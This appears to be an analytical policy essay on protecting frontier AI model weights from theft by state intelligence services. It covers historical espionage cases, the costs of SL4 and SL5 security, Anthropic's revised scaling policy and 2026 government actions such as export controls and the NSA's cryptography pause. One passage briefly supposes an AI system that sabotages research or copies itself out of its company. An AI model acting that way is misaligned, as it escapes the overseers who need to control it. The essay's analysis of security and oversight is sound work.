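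Russian intelligence got into Microsoft that November by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check. The hackers read senior executives' email until Microsoft noticed them in January 2024. *Situational Awareness* cites this break-in as evidence that companies need the government. But both attacks succeeded through mistakes that Microsoft could have corrected on its own, so they are better evidence that it had neglected its defenses. The review board reported that Google had linked the hackers in the first attack to the group behind an earlier breach of Google. Google had learned from that breach, yet Microsoft was still vulnerable to the same group 13 years later.

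The evidence from trading firms is weaker. Aschenbrenner's view that they guard their secrets well rests on conversations with people in the industry. Two months before he published, Jane Street, the firm he named, sued two former traders, accusing them of taking a valuable options strategy to a rival. The parties later settled. No public evidence shows a trading firm resisting a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service, and such a service would usually have little reason to try. Trading firms are a useful model for guarding secrets against competitors, which is much easier than resisting such an operation.

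### Why the public record is misleading

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because defenders rarely publish details of the attacks they stop, which would help the next attacker, and can't report thefts they never notice. Ladish argued that most state attacks go undetected, since most of the names on the NSA's leaked target lists have never been publicly disclosed as victims.

Unreported successes make attackers look less capable than they are, while unreported failures have the opposite effect. Suppose *s* is the share of top state operations that succeed, *a* is the chance that the public hears about a success, and *b* is the chance that it hears about a failure. Successes then make up *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*) of the operations that become public. If *a* is 30 percent and *b* is 1 percent, successes will make up 88 percent of public cases when attackers succeed 20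 percent of the time, and 99 percent when they succeed 80 percent of the time. With only a dozen known cases, the two would look almost the same.

The absence of a known theft is just as hard to interpret. A secret may have stayed safe because its defenses were good or because no top intelligence service made stealing it a priority. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could benefit from such a lack of interest for a while, because their security only has to stay ahead of China's current effort. Once that effort grows, the absence of known thefts in earlier years is weak evidence that a company's defenses will hold.

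This problem is smaller for the Manhattan Project than for the other cases, because deciphered messages and Soviet archives have let historians find spies whom the security officers missed. But historians still disagree about whether a Soviet source known as "Perseus" existed.

### How an AI company differs from a classified program

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 130,000 at the peak, few of whom knew the purpose | Thousands, perhaps 1,000 of whom work with the weights |
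| Users | One military customer | Anyone with an account |
| Outside connections | Remote sites, with officers reading mail and monitoring calls | Constant internet traffic, outside software libraries and cloud suppliers |
| Pace | One main goal over about three years | New models every few months and new software every day |

The number of people who can reach the secret matters more than the total number of staff. Los Alamos had four known spies in a wartime workforce of a few thousand, or roughly one per thousand. If each person with access to a company's weights had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be 63 percent with 1,000 people and 5 percent with 50. The wartime rate may not apply today, since communism attracted many young Americans in the 1930s and a modern intelligence service might rely more on money or threats. But giving fewer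 people access helps whatever the rate is, and a company can do that without anyone's permission.

The other differences mostly favor the classified program. Unlike the bomb's designers, an AI company has to let millions of strangers send requests to its model. Even if the company puts one copy of the model on a classified government network, a thief could try to steal the same weights from a commercial data center. AI systems also change quickly, so a security team's checks may be out of date within days. An AI company that copied a classified program's defenses would therefore be less protected than the program, unless it also kept its best model off the market or released it more slowly.

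### What the cases suggest about each kind of help

Warnings have mostly ended thefts rather than prevented them. Deciphered messages exposed Fuchs after he had handed over the bomb's design, and the 2014 alert led OPM to one intruder while another stayed in the network. A late warning can still help protect algorithmic secrets by stopping a spy from passing on future discoveries, but it does little to protect weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

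Vetting has failed against committed insiders, although these cases don't show how many spies it turned away. Fuchs had been a Communist student in Germany. British security officials had reports of his politics but cleared him anyway, partly because the bomb program needed physicists, and the Americans accepted their word. AI companies compete for equally scarce researchers, so they may face the same temptation to overlook a warning, and better intelligence files would not remove that temptation.

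The threat of prison did not stop Fuchs, who served more than nine years. Hall never faced charges, because the FBI lacked evidence it could use in court. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Manhattan Project's historians thought secrecy had depended mainly on patriotism and loyalty to soldiers. A company with many foreign employees can't count on loyalty to one country, though it may be able to build loyalty to its mission.

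Outside inspection has a better record of finding weaknesses than of getting them fixed. OPM's inspector general had repeatedly reported the agency's security problems, and the agency was already required to use the login check that would have shut out the intruder. If the NSA tested an AI company every quarter, the benefit would depend on whether anyone could force the company to fix what the tests found.

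The evidence is most encouraging for isolation, which apparently kept the F-35's most sensitive data from hackers who had taken terabytes of other data on the plane. Isolation works against remote theft but not against insiders like Martin, who could carry data out, or Fuchs, who understood what he was stealing. These cases don't test armed protection, because none of the thieves used force.

Government control does not guarantee security, even if, as the strong claim holds, only a government-run project could provide it. OPM and the NSA are government agencies, and both were breached. The Manhattan Project had the most complete protection of these cases, yet it lost its main secret within three years. Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test.

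## What would the protection cost, and is it worth buying?

Protection that sometimes fails can still be worth paying for. Secrecy didn't keep the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union, but it probably slowed the Soviet program. Whether an AI company should buy similarly imperfect protection depends on how much money it would spend on buildings, equipment and staff, how long it would wait for suppliers to design chips and builders to put up sites, and how much less its researchers would get done once the defenses were running. The lost research may be the largest of these burdens, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of it.

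### Money

The only public cost figure for SL5 sites appears to be Nevo's "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale data centers that the government would own. Nevo doesn't say how many sites that would buy, how big they would be or how much of the money would go to security. The security share matters most. A large AI data center can cost tens of billions without any special protection, so Nevo's figure doesn't show whether security would add a tenth to the cost or double it.

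The industry has recently raised much larger sums. By June 2026, more than $500 billion had gone into new AI data centers in the United States, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). If "tens of billions" means $20 billion to $90 billion, that is 4 to 18 percent of the data center investment. But investors expected to recover the $500 billion from customers, and shielded walls bring in little extra revenue.

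There seems to be no public estimate of what a company would pay to build an SL5 site privately, or of what a site would cost to run. Running costs could be substantial, because guards, staff investigations and two-person supervision have to continue for as long as the site operates.

Nevo's plan would produce better figures before the government committed most of the money. A feasibility study would examine whether existing government and commercial buildings could be converted. Small pilot sites would then run finished models but not train large ones from scratch. They would test individual defenses, serve government customers and provide emergency housing for models that turned out after training to need top security. Moving a model there would not protect weights that a thief had already copied.

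### Waiting and slower research

Preparation takes years and can go on alongside normal work, but switching the defenses on disrupts research. The SL5 Task Force has set a six-month target for that step, but no company has tried it, so no one has measured how long it takes.

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would allow code to run near the weights only after someone had tested and signed it. An engineer who can now try an idea within minutes might have to wait for approval each time.

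The protection would do more harm to training that spans several sites. Each secure enclave has to fit inside one facility, and anything too big for its limit on outgoing data has to leave on encrypted disks. Sites that train one model together normally exchange updates constantly, and a full set of updates is roughly as large as the model. A limit that made a thief wait 23 days to copy the weights would make each exchange take about as long, so a courier would be much faster than the network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that one kind of training might work with daily deliveries of disks, but they call this speculative and accept that multi-site training may be infeasible. In that case, a company would have to fit its largest training runs into one site or make them smaller.

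Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI research becomes automated, more of a model's value will come from the research it does inside the company than from serving customers. A company at that stage would lose less revenue by isolating its best model from the internet, but every delay to its research would do more harm.

### Karnofsky's argument about a pause

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its safety policy, gives the most pessimistic estimate of the delay in his personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached certain levels of skill at AI research or weapons development. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security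 ready by then without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar, for example by offering models only in very limited settings.

Karnofsky also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake, because some companies are not far behind and would treat it as an opportunity. A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he expected a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic had been in that position when assessing the risk from biological weapons. Nine months after tightening its safeguards, and after paying for a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk.

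Karnofsky quotes RAND's sentence about the national security community, but he mainly argues that the necessary measures would slow work too much for a company that develops AI at high speed. Government vetting and warnings would not remove that objection, because someone would still have to isolate the networks and researchers would still have to work within the restrictions.

His estimate deserves attention because he watched Anthropic's effort to reach ASL-3 from the inside. But he was also defending a change that he had spent about a year pushing for, and that freed his employer from an apparent duty to pause. He gives no schedule or list of tasks, and it is unclear how much security he had in mind. "State-backed programs" could mean the ordinary state operations that SL4 is meant to stop or the top-priority ones that call for SL5.

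The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 supports half of Karnofsky's claim. Two years after his essay is February 2028, and a company that started switching on SL5 at the start of that year would not finish until the summer. But the Task Force thinks companies can do most of the preparation without pausing. If so, the companies that risk a pause lasting years are mainly those that put off the preparation.

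In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund agreed that a company acting alone could fall behind, and said they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They pointed out that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should campaign harder for regulation. They also thought it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which include security. Such a promise would cost money but wouldn't require a pause, so Karnofsky's argument doesn't justify leaving it out.

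In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness, that America should not let its companies push the frontier until they could keep state hackers out. A lead over China is worth little if China can steal it, though American companies often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead.

Whether that makes sense depends on how long the companies would have to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are 12 months ahead, that a theft would erase their lead, and that the chance of theft is 60 percent. On average, they would keep 4.8 months of the lead. If they all stopped for four months to improve their security, and the chance of theft fell to 10 percent, they would keep 90 percent of an eight-month lead, or 7.2 months. With these numbers, they would keep more of the lead by stopping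 as long as the pause was shorter than about 6.7 months. A two-year pause would give China the lead without a theft. So Harjas needs a short pause that every leading company joins, because a thief could otherwise target one that hadn't stopped.

### The effect on safety research

Some safety researchers think strict security would hurt their own work most. Much of the safety research that could produce results soon involves testing the most capable model available, looking for ways to make it misbehave, or building systems to monitor it. The risk of theft grows with the number of people who can run such experiments, so strict security would give fewer researchers access, make them wait longer for approval and leave them fewer colleagues to discuss results with. They also couldn't freely use the newest model as an assistant, even once it was good enough to speed up their work.

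The draft SL5 standard gives this worry some support. It puts mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, inside the most restricted part of the network. Interpretability researchers often need to extract large amounts of data from a model, so a limit on data leaving the network, meant to prevent theft of the weights, would also slow their research.

A slowdown that affected all research equally would harm safety less than it seems. Suppose a dangerous model is 12 months away, and security slows all research by 20 percent. The model would arrive after 15 months, and safety researchers would have done the same 12 months' worth of work by that time. If security slowed safety research by 40 percent and everything else by 20 percent, they would have done only nine months' worth. If rival companies didn't slow down at all, the dangerous model would still arrive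 after 12 months, and safety researchers slowed by 20 percent would have done 9.6 months' worth. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that the harm depends on whether rivals adopt the same restrictions and whether security slows safety research more than other research.

It might not suffer more, because training new models also depends on quick experiments, large amounts of outside software and, increasingly, several sites working together. Anthropic's productivity tests in isolated environments could help settle this if they compared types of research.

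Better security would also reduce some safety risks. Thiergart and colleagues say the defenses against foreign states overlap substantially with those against an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Preventing theft also keeps thieves from removing a model's safeguards. Safety researchers could reasonably accept some delay in return for both benefits, though probably not the loss of access to the models they study.

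### Why a company might refuse a good bargain

Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown shows why a company might refuse security that its country would want. Over a year, that slowdown would set the company back about five weeks. This would erase a one-month lead over its closest rival, but a country with a one-year lead would still be well ahead.

The same gap appears in dollar terms. In the invented example below, strong security costs a company $4 billion, including the value of lost research time, and cuts the chance of theft from 60 to 10 percent. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and the country $50 billion, including the company's $5 billion.

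| | Company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the security (60 percent chance of theft) | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected loss with it (10 percent chance) | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Benefit of the security | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Cost of the security | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Net result | −$1.5 billion | +$21 billion |

The security would cost the company $4 billion but is worth only $2.5 billion to it, so the company declines. The country would gain $25 billion from the same purchase. A subsidy of a little more than $1.5 billion would make the purchase worthwhile for the company, or a law could require the purchase without a subsidy.

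Companies might benefit from a law that made them all slow down. Suppose $3 billion of the $4 billion is business that a company would lose to faster rivals. If those rivals had to slow down too, it would keep that business, and each company would pay $1 billion for $2.5 billion of protection. A voluntary agreement could fail because each company would still prefer to carry on while the others slowed down. A law wouldn't cover foreign companies, though, so they might take some of the $3 billion.

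The case for protecting every company is stronger when several have similar models. Suppose there are three, each with a 60 percent chance of losing its weights, and the country loses $50 billion if any of the three models is stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 94 percent. Protecting one company lowers that chance only to 86 percent, a benefit of about $4 billion, which is no more than the security costs. Protecting all three lowers it to 27 percent, a benefit of about $33 billion for $12 billion. Protecting a single company may therefore not be worth the money to the country, even when protecting all of them is well worth it.

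The example assumes that a company can pay for the drop from 60 to 10 percent itself, and the company still declines, so this doesn't show that companies need the state's expertise. An argument for state powers would need a different assumption, such as that private spending could lower the chance only to 50 percent and the rest of the drop depended on intelligence files or government warnings. In that case, a subsidy alone would achieve little. People who cite competition as a reason for a security partnership have made a case for public money or a binding rule.

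The conclusion also depends heavily on the price. If the security cost $40 billion, which is within Nevo's range, and again cut the chance of theft by 50 percentage points, a theft would have to cost the country more than $80 billion to justify the spending. Someone who thinks America could lose its technological lead because of a stolen model would probably expect losses above that, while someone who expects any model to be out of date within a year might not.

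### Subsidies, rules and buying an option

Anthropic's own commitments follow the same pattern. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will delay development if it has built a highly capable model, no competitor is close and it can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors that have all made such a case. A delay would hardly weaken its competitive position in the first situation because nobody can catch up quickly, or in the second because its rivals have already adopted their own safeguards. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which others take fewer precautions, when a delay would set it back most.

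A government can lower the cost without paying cash. In *Compute in America*, Datta proposed "special compute zones", where companies that met AI security standards would get faster energy permits. Datta thought the main obstacle to powering new data centers was slow permitting caused by the risk of lawsuits, and cited a transmission line that took a decade to approve. The Institute for Progress, where Datta works, wants to combine faster permits and better financing with a government-industry partnership on AI security.

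This trade is attractive because part of what it offers companies is time, which they value more than money. A company that loses five weeks to security checks but gets its power connection a year early still gains time overall. But companies would receive the permits only once and would have to work under the research restrictions every day. The offer would also lose much of its appeal once power became plentiful.

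Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility rather than a business decision. The worked example supports that view whenever a theft would cost the country far more than the company. How well a mandate worked would depend on what it required. Karnofsky warns that when staff think a safety rule is unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. A law that made the SL5 checklist a legal minimum could produce a lot of paperwork and only moderate security. A rule that judged companies by how they fared against skilled test attackers would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

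Nevo would have the country develop the tools for SL5 now, and have companies or agencies deploy them only if the models became important enough. Developing the tools costs money but does not by itself slow anyone's research, so it is relatively cheap insurance.

The option to switch on SL5 helps only if someone uses it in time. Switching it on could take six months, and a state might steal the weights during those months. Karnofsky's "grey zone" makes the timing harder, because the evidence may never be clear enough for everyone to agree that the slowdown is worth it. Setting a trigger in advance would help, such as a test score above which a company must start. But Karnofsky says that Anthropic felt enormous pressure to find that its models had not reached the levels that would have required a pause, so someone outside the company should probably run the test.

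### Stopping terrorists and criminals first

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They considered SL5 a daunting goal, and arguably a much less important one than keeping out insiders and attackers without state backing, for which SL3 or SL4 would be enough. They expected the great powers to restrain one another, since each could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. The threat of sabotage doesn't deter terrorists, who have no data centers to lose.

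There are good reasons to keep out weaker thieves first. A government that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists, so stopping weaker thieves limits how many people hold the model even if one state steals it. Companies still around SL3 would have to take many of the same steps to reach SL5 anyway.

Karnofsky also favors broad security over extreme protection for one asset. He isn't sure that model weights are the best thing to protect. He thinks Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from dull improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Those improvements would also protect algorithmic secrets and training data, while limits on outgoing data do little to protect either.

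The objection is that terrorists and states would use a stolen model differently. A terrorist group is unlikely to have the chips and engineers to build a more advanced one, but a state could use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. The threat of sabotage may not prevent that, because a data center used to catch up with old models looks much the same from outside as one close to a breakthrough. A determined state could also build its cluster deep underground. Stopping terrorists first therefore makes good sense for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but less sense for one that could automate AI research, because a state would gain so much from stealing it.

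### Limiting the damage after a theft

Another approach is to reduce the harm a stolen model can do. A thief needs chips to run the model, so export controls can limit how many copies run at once. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, and governments can stockpile vaccines and fix software vulnerabilities before anyone uses the model to exploit them. Anthropic plans to do a little of this. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, it promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them early.

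These measures keep working if a company's defenses fail, and they also help when the dangerous model was never stolen, for example because another developer published it. Even if they only halved the damage and left the odds of theft unchanged, they would save the country $15 billion in the worked example.

Measures that limit the harm from a stolen model work best when the harm is specific and slow. A vaccine doesn't help against a state that uses the stolen model to design better models, and restricting chip imports would do little to stop that state from starting if it already has large data centers. The company may also not discover the theft for months or years, so any response that depends on discovering it could come too late.

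### Settling for SL4 and binding the rivals

Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams or greatly help capable groups create new biological or chemical weapons. In its old policy, Anthropic presented similar protection as something it would do itself. Williams and Freund said the change weakened its future security commitments, though its existing protections stayed in place.

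SL4 looks too low for what Anthropic wants it to achieve. Under the policy, developers of models that can automate AI research should show that theft won't make even groups backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But this is the sort of model those states would mount a top-priority operation to steal.

Anthropic's possible answer is to reduce the number of attackers that companies must defend against. Its policy bases the required security on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies and countries that had joined such a regime would not have to guard their weights against one another. If China and the United States both enforced strict rules on dangerous models, any weights China stole would still be subject to strict rules. SL4 might then be enough to deal with everyone else, and companies could avoid much of the expense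 and delay of SL5.

But the regime would have to be credible, and checking compliance could create new risks. Inspectors would need to see what happens inside data centers, and a foreign intelligence service would try to place its own people among the inspectors. A state could also follow the safety rules and still steal a model for its military or its industries. Anthropic argues that theft could lead to catastrophe, while a government may object just as strongly to losing its advantage.

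No such regime covers the most capable states today. Until one does, Anthropic's own test requires protection against those states' top-priority operations, which SL4 was not designed to provide.

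## What control would a company give up in exchange for help?

A company can plan for the money and research time that stronger security requires. If it accepts government help, it may also give up some freedom to decide what to study, whom to employ and when to release a model. Officials don't always have to write these limits into an agreement, because a company that can't easily replace their help has its own reasons to do what they want.

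### How help turns into leverage

A government's leverage depends on how much a company would lose if the help stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government vetting and warnings save a company $2 billion in expected losses from theft. The company would accept a demand that cost it $1 billion rather than lose that help. But if private services could save it $1.5 billion instead, losing the government's help would cost the company only $0.5 billion, and it would refuse the same demand.

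This is awkward for anyone who makes the middle claim, because if companies need powers that only a state has, they can't get them from anyone else when the state wants something in return.

The NSA would also have something to lose if it withheld warnings from a developer that had annoyed it. If it kept quiet about a Chinese plan to steal the developer's model, China might get the model. A threat to stop all warnings is therefore hard to believe.

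Officials can threaten someone's clearance more credibly because they can single out one person. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have mostly declined to second-guess decisions about who may hold a clearance. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected false claims about the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned about a week later. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. A similar order would do much more harm to a frontier company that let only cleared people handle its weights.

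Even a simple name check gives an agency a say in hiring. If the agency objects to an applicant without giving reasons, the company can't tell whether the applicant is a suspected spy or has merely criticized the agency.

The government can have some of this influence without making a threat. A company that relies on the NSA's warnings might decide not to campaign against a surveillance law, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. This influence is therefore hard to measure, but the US government is publicly known to have intervened in frontier companies' affairs at least four times in 2026.

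### Early access under the June order

Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists protections that come with this access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

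Formally, a company gives up nothing by staying out. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump cited no statute that would let the government compel anyone. Trump's executive order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the White House had said it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

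Nobody has defined "trusted partner" under the order or said how long a participating company's model may stay in the stage between government access and public release. Just Security concludes that the government and a developer could limit a model to a small group indefinitely. The company might like that arrangement, since the company would help choose who got the model and could exclude smaller rivals.

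The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but refused to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so outsiders can't compare what companies agreed to with the promises in the order.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. A company can't easily check the nationality of everyone with an account, which may be why Americans lost access too.

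The Commerce Department's authority over exports applies whether or not a company has ever accepted help with its security. The department also did not need inside information from a partnership. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because officials followed no formal test or agreed threshold and used export law for a purpose Congress had not designed it for.

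Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration allowed a broad launch on about July 8.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is certain that OpenAI had noted what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives, but still an inference. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to the news site PYMNTS.

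OpenAI's experience suggests that close contact with officials can make government control less disruptive. Its broad launch was 12 days late, but no customer lost a model they were already using, while Anthropic's customers lost two models for 19 days. This is weak evidence because there are only two cases and they involved different models. OpenAI might also have complied less readily without Anthropic's example.

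### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that can shut a supplier out of defense work. The dispute over the label went to federal court. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

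The department was relying on its power as a buyer. Anthropic was exposed to that power because it sold to the military, and would have been even if no agency had ever helped guard its weights. But a dispute over sales can also affect security, because a company that loses its classified contracts may also lose the facility clearance that lets it receive classified warnings.

The dispute also shows why "the government" can be a misleading term. By June, intelligence agencies were using Mythos to test classified systems, while the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, was fighting the model's developer, Anthropic. The agencies evidently needed the model, which gave the company some leverage, but not enough to end the dispute.

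### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's request that companies stop their research on breaking encryption is the best evidence for people who worry about partnerships. VandeHei reported that the request came after the companies told the agency about their unexpectedly fast progress.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, gives the fullest account. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, Google's work came almost to a standstill in November, and OpenAI also paused. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

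No one has identified a law that required the companies to stop. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's draft rules on clearances and first access to findings would be formal requirements, how officials would impose them, or who would enforce them. Agencies often require clearances for work on government secrets, but they have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

The NSA could act early in this case because companies had told it about unpublished work. Companies could do this without receiving help with their own security, but a security partnership would create more occasions to share such news. The episode also gives companies a reason to share less. A company that expects a report to stop its research may delay the report or understate its progress. If that happened often, the NSA would know less about which models to protect.

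One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause covered one field of research, while the 90 days describe the models' overall ability, so these figures don't show that Anthropic lost about two-thirds of its lead.

The companies also had their own reasons to be careful. Code-breaking methods would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies, so a company that knew its security was around SL3 might sensibly have stopped making such discoveries even if nobody had asked it to.

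### How much power a partnership adds

| Action in 2026 | Power the government used | Did it depend on a security partnership? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | None that compels; companies volunteer | The arrangement is itself a partnership, but mainly for testing models |
| Withdrawal of Mythos and Fable | Export controls | No |
| Limits on military use | The Pentagon's choice of suppliers | No, though Anthropic was already selling to the military |
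| Cryptography pause | A request, with no known legal order behind it | Partly, because companies had reported their progress |

The government did not need a security partnership to take its most forceful actions, the export controls and the supply-chain label. A company that refused all help in order to stay independent would still have been exposed to both. Partnership therefore adds less to the government's power than critics fear, at least when officials are willing to use the strongest laws they have.

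Accepting government help gives officials more power to get their way through private requests. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon's label in court because there was an official decision to challenge. A company that agrees to a private request has no order to contest. A company can refuse, but after June 12 it had to wonder whether export controls would follow.

Officials seem to have used this quieter power more than the public knew. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models or give the officials' reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were sensible.

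How much control a company gives up also depends on the form of help. A company that receives briefings is free to ignore the advice. A name check lets the agency that runs it influence hiring. If staff need clearances for their ordinary work, officials can interrupt that work by withdrawing the clearances. A company could reduce this risk by keeping classified warnings within a small security team and leaving its researchers uncleared, but government vetting would then protect it less.

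### Why companies and officials want closer ties

Some companies have asked for more government involvement. In 2025, Anthropic requested classified channels and faster clearances. Altman told a podcast in December that access to code-breaking research was "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". An OpenAI executive made a similar argument for mandatory tests of advanced models, telling Politico, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally."

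Just Security suspects that leading companies have a less public-spirited motive and want to borrow the state's authority, help write the rules and keep competitors out. Both explanations could be right. A company may sincerely think an elected government should make a dangerous decision and still prefer that the government consult it first.

Officials argue that cooperation prevents harm. In *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), an unnamed US official says that disasters involving encryption are less likely while companies and the government work together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation "essential" to both commercial leadership and national security. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on September 29, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White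 House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Within ten weeks, Clayton publicly reminded companies that they had promised in the accord to act responsibly.

The best argument for giving up some control is that private control isn't very accountable either. If the government stays out, a few executives decide who may use a model that can find flaws in a bank's software, or whether to continue research that could break the encryption everyone relies on. Most of the people a mistake would hurt are not shareholders or customers, and they can't vote the executives out.

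That is a good reason for public authority over such decisions, but a weaker reason for exercising it in secret, because voters can't judge decisions they never hear about. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies go to court and perhaps keep for itself the power to override the president. It warns that officials could otherwise approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

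That think tank often criticizes Trump, but conservatives have raised a similar concern. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions. A demand for safety information might seem reasonable at first, but a later administration could demand changes to what a model may say.

### Publication, outside research and whistleblowing

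A security partnership can limit what the public learns even without formal classification. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they did not mention the pause, which the public learned about from reporters' anonymous sources.

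Researchers often hold back details of a flaw until others can fix it, so some secrecy was sensible. But the secrecy also left outsiders unable to judge the danger. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value.

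The NSA's involvement makes it harder to decide when to stop keeping a flaw secret. The agency helps defend American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might want time to use a flaw before anyone repairs it. Security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the agency saw each discovery first, a company would need a firm deadline for telling the people who could fix the flaw.

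Anthropic and OpenAI also defended research on breaking cryptography. They wrote that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This weakens the case for a long pause more than the case for a short one that gives companies time to secure their findings.

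AI safety research could face similar limits if officials classified models and training methods, as Arnold proposed. Evaluators such as METR would need clearances to examine a company's defenses and permission to publish their findings. University researchers could not check a claim that a model was safe if the evidence was secret. Under the June order, officials may share their assessments with outside researchers "as appropriate", so the public might learn that the NSA had tested a model but not what the result was.

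Classification could also expose whistleblowers to prison for talking to a reporter. Cleared employees can take concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but those channels exist mainly for misconduct in government programs, so they may not suit a complaint that a private company has cut corners on safety. A partnership could exempt safety concerns from its secrecy rules or let employees report them to a cleared outside body, but companies and officials would have to agree on this before a dispute arose.

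### Foreign staff, customers and governments

The NSA's draft rules would force companies to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or limit key research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might find their own work classified and lose the right to see it. They could then join a company abroad, which would gain their skills and what they remembered of the classified work.

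Soghoian thinks foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is a strong objection to restricting research that others can repeat, but a weaker one to guarding a particular set of weights, because a foreign company can't recreate those exact weights through its own research.

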